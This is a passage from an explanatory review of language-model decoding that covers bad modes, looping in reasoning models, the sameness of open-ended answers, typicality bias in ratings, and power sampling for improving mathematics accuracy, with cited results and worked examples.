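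Yoshida and colleagues found clearer evidence of a fault in a story-writing model. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to write the last sentence of short stories, then searched for the most probable ending to each story. That ending was empty for 28.7% of the stories, and the model gave the empty ending a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000. They attribute this to the model rather than to its training data, because the training stories were so clean. They suspect that fine-tuning had not completely overwritten what GPT-2 had previously learned about when a text ends.

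### A perfect model can have a bad mode

A model trained perfectly on imperfect data will reproduce faults at the same rate as they occur in the data. Yoshida and colleagues show that even a tiny rate of faults can be enough to make a faulty output the most probable one.

Suppose there are $N$ good outputs, all equally probable, and $M$ bad outputs, also equally probable. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are bad. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad output a probability of $\varepsilon/M$. A bad output is the mode when

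$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \varepsilon > \frac{M}{M+N}.$$

If a simple sentence has 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, a bad translation becomes the mode only when more than a third ($10/30$) of the training examples are bad.

If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ possible good abstracts and still only 10 bad ones, the threshold drops to about 8 bad examples in $10^{30}$. If one example in a trillion is bad, each bad abstract is about $10^{17}$ times as probable as each good one, yet someone sampling from the model would see a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws on average.

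Each bad output is more probable than any single good one because there are so few bad outputs. The noise's probability is divided among only ten texts, while the probability of good writing is divided among an enormous number. Yoshida and colleagues call these bad outputs low-entropy distractors. Examples include an empty output, since there is only one way to write nothing, and a copy of the prompt. They cite experiments in which Ott and colleagues added examples to a translation model's training data that had a copy of the source as the "translation". Searching for probable outputs then produced more degenerate results, especially when the model was more uncertain.

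The threshold falls quickly as outputs get longer. Suppose a writer makes $n$ choices, each between two equally good options, so that there are $2^n$ good outputs, and suppose there are 10 bad ones. The threshold is about 1% after 10 choices, 1 in 100,000 after 20 and 1 in 100 million after 30. An empty output would eventually become the mode unless its probability fell at a similar rate.

Yoshida and colleagues found that, in a Chinese-to-English translation model, the probability of an empty translation fell only moderately as the source sentence got longer, so the most probable translation was empty more often for longer sentences. LLaMA-7B and its fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, showed a similar pattern. The base model gave the empty response a typical probability of about 1 in 9,000, and Guanaco gave it about 1 in 400,000. If each token of a response has probability 0.7, the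 response becomes less probable than the empty one at 26 tokens for the base model and at 37 for Guanaco, so even this large improvement allows only 11 more tokens. For both fine-tuned models, the prompts whose most probable response was empty were generally open-ended questions.

The argument proves that bad data could produce these modes, but it doesn't show how much of the effect bad data causes in any real model. It also assumes that all good outputs are equally probable. If a few good outputs are much more common than the rest, they can remain the most probable at a much higher noise rate.

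### When the mode is clean and the samples are not

Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, the training data consists of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model's samples would contain ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 ($0.9^{100}$) would contain none. But the mode has no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than incorrectly.

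A story can be misspelled in a vast number of ways, so each misspelled version has a very low probability. Such scattered errors degrade samples but don't affect the mode, which is the single most probable output. A few repeated bad outputs, however, can make the mode bad while affecting almost no samples. Low temperatures and nucleus sampling work well against scattered errors because they suppress or discard improbable tokens, but they offer no similar protection when the most probable output is itself bad.

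### Searching among outputs of one length

If a small set of bad outputs ranks above the good ones in probability, excluding that set should leave a good output as the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues call this attribute-conditional search, which looks for the most probable output among those with a chosen property, such as a particular length.

They first did this exactly for the Chinese-to-English model, with translations of up to 12 tokens. One source sentence was a headline about a bombing that killed four people in a tourist area of Thailand.

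| Required length | Most probable translation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 tokens | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 tokens | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 tokens | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The translation gains detail as the required length increases, and the 12-token version is even more probable than the 8-token one. This pattern was common. Outputs were often cut off when the required length was too short, but almost all were fluent and relevant when it was long enough. Too long a length can lead to padding, as in the best 12-token translation of a sentence meaning "Now I'm your family", which has a hash sign at each end. For the story model, all 30 randomly chosen fixed-length endings were grammatical and relevant.

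These results are strong evidence against the idea that all highly probable text is bad. But they cover only short outputs, because exact search with a required length quickly requires too much computation as that length grows. Loops usually need more than 12 tokens to develop, so the experiments could not show whether long outputs would be equally good.

For longer outputs, Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate method. They trained a classifier to estimate, from a partial output, the probability that the finished output would have the desired property. At each step, beam search adds the logarithm of this estimate to the partial output's log-likelihood. For LLaMA-7B, the desired property was a high score from a separate reward model. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the classifier-guided outputs 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. The rest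 were ties.

This improvement depended on the reward model's information about quality, so although the experiment shows that LLaMA gave good responses fairly high likelihood, it doesn't show that likelihood could identify them. Setting a required length takes less outside information, but someone still has to know that length is the problem and choose a suitable one.

### Tasks with one right answer

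If the mode is vulnerable because a task has many good outputs, tasks with a single right answer should have good modes. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tested this on word inflection in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*. The model receives a word's dictionary form and a grammatical description, and must produce the correct form. For example, given the German word "Bruder" (brother) and "genitive plural", it should produce "Brüder".

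Across 90 languages, the most probable output of a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, was never empty. Exact search did not reduce accuracy, which was 90.37%, compared with 90.34% for greedy decoding. The most probable output typically had a probability of about 0.54, compared with about 0.001 for the empty string. These results contradict the claim that neural models are inherently unsuited to generating language.

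A second model, based on a hidden Markov model, had an empty mode in 2.03% of cases, nearly all in languages with little training data. The highest rate was 81.25%, for Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples. Forster and colleagues therefore leave open whether translation may have bad modes because it allows many correct answers or because it would need far more training data than anyone has. Inflected words are also much shorter than sentences, so their probability tends to fall less.

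Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, made a closer comparison by using two tasks that both produce whole sentences, translation and grammar correction. They trained Transformers of the same size for each task, without label smoothing. Human translations of the same sentence differed from each other much more than human corrections did. As the beam widened, translation quality peaked at a width of 4 and then fell sharply, while correction quality levelled off at about 10. On average, the most probable correction had 40% of the total probability.

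This contrast is harder to explain by length, so it supports the idea that open-ended tasks are more vulnerable. However, copying the input, one of the usual distractors, also does little harm in grammar correction because the copied sentence is often nearly right, whereas in translation it is a complete failure.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. The mode can hold a tiny share of the probability, as Eikema and Aziz argue, and also be bad because of rare noise, as Yoshida and colleagues argue. Noise in the data and faults in the model also add up. An empty output becomes the mode once it is more probable than any other output, and its probability can come from bad examples, label smoothing or behavior left over from earlier training.

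Better models and cleaner data should therefore help, but with diminishing returns. In the example with repeated choices between two options, making bad outputs ten times rarer allows only three or four more choices before a bad output becomes the mode again. So a well-trained model can still have a bad mode.

The typicality explanation applies even without noise or model error, as the coin shows. It best explains text that is fluent but bland, while noise best explains empty outputs and copied prompts. If noise is the main problem, the most probable long text should be good once every distractor is removed. If typicality matters more, that text should still be unusually predictable, like the sequence of 100 heads. Exact searches could settle this, but so far they have stopped at 12 tokens.

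## Do current models still loop and sound alike?

Exact search is practical only for short outputs, so tests for loops in newer models use greedy decoding. Blandness needs a separate test, because a model can avoid loops and still give nearly the same answer every time.

### Reasoning models loop at low temperatures

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open ones on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, and counted a response as looping if any string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. These are the rates at temperature zero:

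| Model | Parameters | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
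| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 45% |

Larger models in the same family looped less. Most models also looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception. They often found the answer and then looped while stating it, which happened more on easy problems because they solved more of those.

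Several instruction-tuned models that do not write long chains of reasoning, including the ordinary Phi-4, looped very little. Others looped more, but still less than their related reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suspect that reasoning models loop more because the written-out reasoning in their training data often restates, backtracks and starts again. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. The trend with size suggests that larger models would loop less, but Pipis and colleagues conjecture that some problems may be hard enough to make any model loop.

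### How learning errors become loops

OpenThinker3 was trained by distillation, on responses written by a larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher does, but the smaller OpenThinker3 looped about seven times as often. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to errors in what the student model learned, and describe two ways such errors cause loops.

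The first occurs when the right next step is hard to identify. Suppose the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time and restates something already known the other 30%. The right step depends on the problem, and there are $n$ equally common possibilities that the student cannot tell apart. Pipis and colleagues prove that the student then fits its training data best by giving restatement a probability of 0.3 and each possible step a probability of $0.7/n$.

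| Steps the student cannot tell apart | Probability of each step | Probability of restating | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | The right step |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | One of the two steps |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Restating |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Restating |

When the student splits the probability of making progress among three or more possible next steps, restating becomes the most likely single step. Greedy decoding therefore restates, even though the teacher usually makes progress. The student then faces the same choice and restates again. Splitting probability among many acceptable translations can likewise make an empty translation the most probable output.

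In one AIME problem, 12 letters are paired to make two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its response just before the final loop, then sampled 50 continuations from it and 50 from its teacher model at a temperature of 0.7. They used GPT-5 to check the continuations against a list of key insights. It found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's.

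Small errors can cause the second kind of loop if they persist. Pipis and colleagues trained a small model on puzzles in which it had to search five branches for a goal, returning to the start after each dead end. It should have given each branch a probability of 0.2, but it slightly favoured some. It gave the same branch the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits to the start, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same dead ends. The model solved 44% of the puzzles with greedy decoding and about 99% with sampling.

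A higher temperature reduces both kinds of loop, which is why most providers recommend one for reasoning models. It works well when the errors are small. In the five-branch puzzle, the model's searches at temperature 1 were about as long as a perfect learner's. But a higher temperature cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. In a version where the model could not learn which branch was right, its searches at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, and it solved only 72% of the puzzles. Similarly, the real student models rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

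### Loops in a commercial system

Loops also occur outside contest mathematics. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explains the code of financial software, handling 20 transactions in a row. In 75% to 80% of runs, the model repeated itself until it reached its token limit, for example by writing the same method name again and again. The loops increased processing time by 43% to 471%.

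Beam search with a width of 5 eliminated the repetition when it was set to stop as soon as it had five complete outputs. This is surprising because beam search was one of the methods that made GPT-2 loop. The repetition rate was 0% with this setting and 60% without it, probably because an endless loop never becomes a complete output, so the search can finish without it.

Wang and colleagues also got good results from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Their rejected answers contained deliberate repetition. As with unlikelihood training, the developers had to identify the fault before they could train against it.

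### How alike are open-ended answers?

A request such as "write a metaphor about time" has no single right answer for a model to converge on. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests like this one from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, at a temperature of 1. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

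When a model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), repeated part of this work with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Answers from the same model to the same request again had an average similarity of about 0.8, so newer models had not become more varied on this measure. The reply differs from the original work in how it interprets this number.

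Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study. So the models' answers are more alike than the shared topic explains, but by much less than the original comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

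The metaphor about time was the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported two visible groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label each answer by its content and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones, while weaving appeared in 13.6% and 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

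It is still unclear whether people's answers would vary more. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might often choose it too, and neither study had a sound set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares models with people, but on the uncertainty within a piece of writing, not on how much answers to the same request vary from person to person. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that model outputs are not always too uniform and can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

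This uniformity limits what best-of-N selection can do. If four in five samples use the same metaphor, the scorer has few alternatives to choose from, and a score based on agreement will favour that metaphor regardless of its merit.

### Do human raters favour probable text?

Models may sound alike because people prefer familiar writing, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They cite psychological research in which people tended to like things they had seen before and to judge easily read text as more truthful. If raters have this bias, a reward model trained on their choices will learn it, and reinforcement learning will then favour likely text even though nobody chose likelihood as a goal. Collecting more ratings would not help, because they would have the same bias.

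Zhang, Yu and colleagues model the reward for an answer $y$ to a given prompt. Leaving out a noise term that is the same for every answer, it is

$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \log p(y),$$

where $U(y)$ is the answer's real usefulness, $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for it and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result of this training is a model whose probabilities are proportional to

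$$p(y)^{\gamma} \times e^{U(y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta.$$

The second factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so training just raises their base-model probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. Suppose three equally funny jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 2$ these become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and with $\gamma = 5$ they become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. This sharpening has the same effect as applying a low temperature to whole outputs.

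Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers were to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability per token tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07.

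This is good evidence that ratings and likelihood are correlated, but weaker evidence of a bias, because clear, well-organised answers may be both more probable and more helpful, even among answers matched on correctness. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in about 54% to 62% of pairs, but those pairs were not matched on correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

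The measured effect is also much smaller than the formula suggests. The estimate of $\alpha$, 0.57, uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total. For a 200-token answer, the equivalent $\alpha$ for the total is 0.57/200, or 0.00285. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is then about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is used directly. An exponent of 1.03 is like a temperature of 0.97, which would barely reduce variety. The effect is larger for short answers, with $\gamma$ at about 1.29 for a 20-token joke. Typicality bias of this size could contribute to the sameness of long answers but seems too weak to be the main cause.

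### Which stage of training reduces variety?

In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' own test on poems, more than two-thirds of the loss in diversity came before the model had seen any preference pairs, which suggests that preference data were not the main cause. The base version of a 70-billion-parameter model had a diversity score of 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after DPO, the preference-training step.

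In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training. They measured how much 16 answers varied in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Change, as a share of the base model's diversity | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, a reasoning model | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
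| Instruct, which answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The reasoning model lost the most variety when it learned from examples written by only two teacher models. Preference training mattered more for the Instruct model, which had learned from a wider range of sources. Other models can also lose variety at different stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, which found that fine-tuning on examples preserved variety but DPO, a preference-training method, reduced it.

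Repetition in the training examples can lead directly to repetition in the output. The same paper cites research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, identifies another cause in the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. These markers reduced variety even at high temperatures.

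Training made the Think and Instruct models' stories more alike but also better, so some of the lost variety was worth losing. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a model judge preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of its variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested whether a model that learns to write predictable text also learns to prefer it. The study followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through fine-tuning and DPO. The trained models' stories were 7% to 25% less surprising per token than the base models' stories, as measured by a model from the other family, and nearly all of the change appeared before DPO. When asked which of two stories was better, the trained models favoured the more predictable one hardly more than their base models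 had. The estimated increase was less than one percentage point, although the data allow for as much as about five on the most different pairs. This is evidence against a strong transfer of typicality bias from writing to judging, at least in small models. The study did not test reward models trained on human choices.

### Asking for more variety

A model can describe alternatives that it almost never samples. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts for which every option should have been equally likely. The models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. For some prompts the gap between logits was over 14, or odds of more than a million to one. A temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

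Changing the request can work better than changing the temperature. Verbalized sampling, the method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. On creative writing tasks, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. The probabilities may not be essential, though. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers.

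Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were better.

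## When does favouring likely answers improve accuracy?

Selecting for likelihood makes stories and chat responses worse, but it often helps with mathematics. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, drew 50 responses to each question and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding. On competition mathematics problems, correct samples from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones.

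Favouring likely answers can improve accuracy even for a model that is usually wrong, as long as the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one. For example, if the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, an ordinary sample is wrong 70% of the time, but the most probable answer is right.

### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the probability of each complete output to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

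$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, this is the model's ordinary distribution. As $\alpha$ grows, probability concentrates on the mode. In the example above, $\alpha = 4$ raises the right answer's probability from 30% to 92%.

Ordinary low-temperature sampling sharpens one token at a time, regardless of what may follow. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that works out 2 + 2. Its first token is PLAN with probability 0.4 or GUESS with probability 0.6. It then answers 4 with probability 0.95 after PLAN and 0.55 after GUESS, and otherwise answers 5.

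| Output | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN, then 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| PLAN, then 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GUESS, then 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GUESS, then 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Total for the right answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

At the first token, GUESS is more probable than PLAN, so a low temperature favours it even more. The power distribution instead favours the most probable complete output. That output starts with PLAN, because PLAN almost always leads to the same ending, while GUESS splits its probability between two endings.

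The power distribution favours PLAN because its ending is predictable, whether or not that ending is right. If PLAN instead led to 5 with probability 0.95, the total probability of the right answer would be 0.35 under ordinary sampling and 0.31 under the power distribution.

### The sharpening account of self-improvement

It is puzzling that a model could improve using only its own scores, which add no new information. Huang and colleagues argue that the model already contains knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Finding the most probable response can take impractically long, but computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. A system can therefore generate many candidates and use the model's probabilities to choose among them. Huang and colleagues count both this selection and training on the selected responses as forms of sharpening.

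They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and computes their likelihoods needs a number of samples that grows with the average of 1 divided by the mode's probability. For example, if the mode has probability 1/100, the system needs about 100 samples to find it once.

Choosing the most probable of a limited number of samples can give a good answer even when the model's most probable response overall is useless. Yoshida and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's most probable response was often an empty one, although the model typically gave it a probability of only about 1 in 9,000. At that rate, 50 samples have about a 0.6% chance of including an empty response, so the choice is usually among 50 non-empty responses.

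The theory covers how to reach the most probable response, but it does not prove that this response is good. Huang and colleagues call it a "tacit assumption" of their approach that it is, so the case for favouring likely responses rests on experiments.

### Matching a model trained with reinforcement learning

The most striking of these experiments came from Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They tried to sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution when only the relative probabilities of its outcomes are known. Their version works as follows:

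1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare the two versions' likelihoods raised to the power $\alpha$, correcting for how easily the rewriting step produces each. Keep the new version with a probability that depends on this comparison.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

The results would follow the power distribution exactly with unlimited repetitions. With ten repetitions, the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on mathematics problems.

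Karan and Du compared this with a model trained by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They used three benchmarks: MATH500, with 500 competition mathematics problems; HumanEval, with 164 programming tasks; and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. These are the percentages correct for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

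| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Without any training, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics, nearly matched it on science questions and did better on code, which GRPO's training did not cover. But a low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. On HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini scored 21.3% before GRPO training, 13.4% after it, and 73.2% with power sampling instead. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore came from power sampling's gain, and the rest from GRPO making the model worse at code.

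Power sampling's answers to the mathematics problems averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling, even though shorter outputs normally have higher total likelihood.

### Samplers that act as a search

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. As $\alpha$ rises, Karan and Du's method accepts almost any rewrite that raises the likelihood and rejects almost any that lowers it, so it behaves like a hill-climbing search for more probable text.

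Talwar and colleagues found a different fault in a faster sampler from *Power-SMC* (2026). That method writes many candidates in parallel and weights each by how well it matches the power distribution. When the weights become too uneven, it discards low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones. In a run with 64 candidates, only about eight still had significant weight within 64 tokens, and the final outputs shared just six distinct beginnings. On one example mathematics problem, raising $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 4 barely affected the likelihoods of the outputs, although it should have increased them.

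If the samplers succeed by searching for probable text, a simpler search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues built one that generates 16 candidates at a low temperature. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable candidates and replaces the others with copies of them. They also tried ordinary best-of-N selection, by total log-probability and by mean log-probability per token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

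| Method | Base, MATH500 | Base, GPQA | Instruct, MATH500 | Instruct, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 |
| Best-of-N, mean log-probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 |

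On MATH500, the simple search came within 0.6 points of Power-SMC for the base model and matched it for the instruction-tuned model. Choosing by total log-probability was no better than taking a single low-temperature sample from the base model, but choosing by mean log-probability added about four points. On GPQA, the base model's best result was only 3.6 points above ordinary sampling, or about seven questions.

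Other results are less favourable to simple selection. Ji and colleagues estimated the power distribution by generating several continuations before choosing each block of text. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, their method scored 70.8%, compared with 65.0% for choosing the most probable of 32 complete samples. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed Karan and Du's algorithm to rewrite at positions where the model's uncertainty had just jumped. These positions often involve a real choice, such as which proof method to use. The change raised the MATH500 score for Qwen2.5-7B from 67.4% to 71.9%. With a similar token budget, the modified algorithm also beat best-of-N selection by mean log-probability in 11 of 12 comparisons.

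Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to faster convergence on the power distribution. But their method's outputs also had higher likelihoods than the original algorithm's, so a better search for probable text would explain the result equally well. Separating the two explanations requires sampling from a close approximation of the power distribution.

### What happens at the real target

Talwar and colleagues tried to do this by training a model. They rewarded it for outputs to which the original model assigned high probability, and penalised it for moving too far from the original. With the right balance between reward and penalty, the optimal model's output distribution is exactly the power distribution. They could also measure progress towards it during training, which is hard to do with the samplers.

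The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short outputs, so no accuracy was reported for it. The instruction-tuned version improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method tested on that model. Phi-3.5-mini reached 43.6% on MATH500, above ordinary sampling (38.9%) but below Power-SMC (46.6%).

Yoshida and colleagues' argument about rare bad outputs can explain the collapse. With $N$ equally probable good responses and one bad response of probability $\varepsilon$, the bad one has more probability in the power distribution than all the good ones combined when

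$$\varepsilon^{\alpha} > N\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{which for } \alpha = 4 \text{ means roughly} \qquad \varepsilon > N^{-3/4}.$$

With 20 good responses, the bad one needs a probability of about 10% to be returned most of the time. With $2^{100}$, about 3 in $10^{23}$ is enough. A written-out solution to a mathematics problem can vary in enormously many ways, so even a very rare tendency to stop early can make a perfect sampler return the short output most of the time. Imperfect samplers avoid this because they rarely or never encounter the short output, much as beam search gave good translations by missing the empty ones.

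Instruction tuning helps because it teaches the model how long a response should be, so the model is much less likely to stop early. Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening needs a model with a strong sense of suitable length.

Base models can still benefit from training towards a modified target. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own candidate answers, giving more weight to those favoured by the power distribution of a frozen copy. The MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also a base model, rose from 50.3% to 73.3% with ordinary sampling and from 70.1% to 78.5% at a temperature of 0.25.

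Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues correct for length. Each new token tends to lower an unfinished candidate's weight, so candidates that finish early would otherwise have an advantage. To offset this, the method lowers the weights of finished candidates at the average rate of the unfinished ones. The training also stopped well short of its target. In runs on a smaller model, they estimated that training had sharpened the next-token probabilities by an exponent of at most 2.02, although the target was 4. Partial sharpening with a length correction can therefore help a base model, even if reaching the exact target would cause a collapse.

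When Talwar and colleagues mildly sharpened the instruction-tuned model by training it with $\alpha = 1.5$, large sets of its samples were also more likely than sets from the original model to include at least one correct answer. Stronger sharpening reduced this chance because the samples became too similar.

### When the most probable answer is wrong

Even with length under control, sharpening helps only if correct answers are more probable than incorrect ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give an exact rule for a single question. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance that a sample from the power distribution is correct, and let $\delta(\alpha)$ be the average log-likelihood of its correct outputs minus that of its incorrect ones. Then

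$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\,\bigl(1 - P(\alpha)\bigr)\,\delta(\alpha).$$

If half the samples are correct, raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 increases accuracy by about five percentage points when $\delta$ is 2 and reduces it by about five when $\delta$ is −2. The effect is small when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong.

The gap can also change sign as $\alpha$ rises. At very high values, only the most probable correct output and the most probable incorrect one matter. If correct outputs are more probable on average but the most probable output is incorrect, accuracy first rises and eventually falls. This resembles the likelihood trap that Zhang and colleagues found in human ratings.

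Xiao and colleagues tested five exponents $\alpha$ from 1 to 16 on 20 questions from MATH500. Accuracy on one question was highest at $\alpha = 16$, while the model already answered another correctly every time at $\alpha = 2$. Using $\alpha = 4$ for every question gave an average accuracy 17 percentage points lower than using the best exponent for each question.

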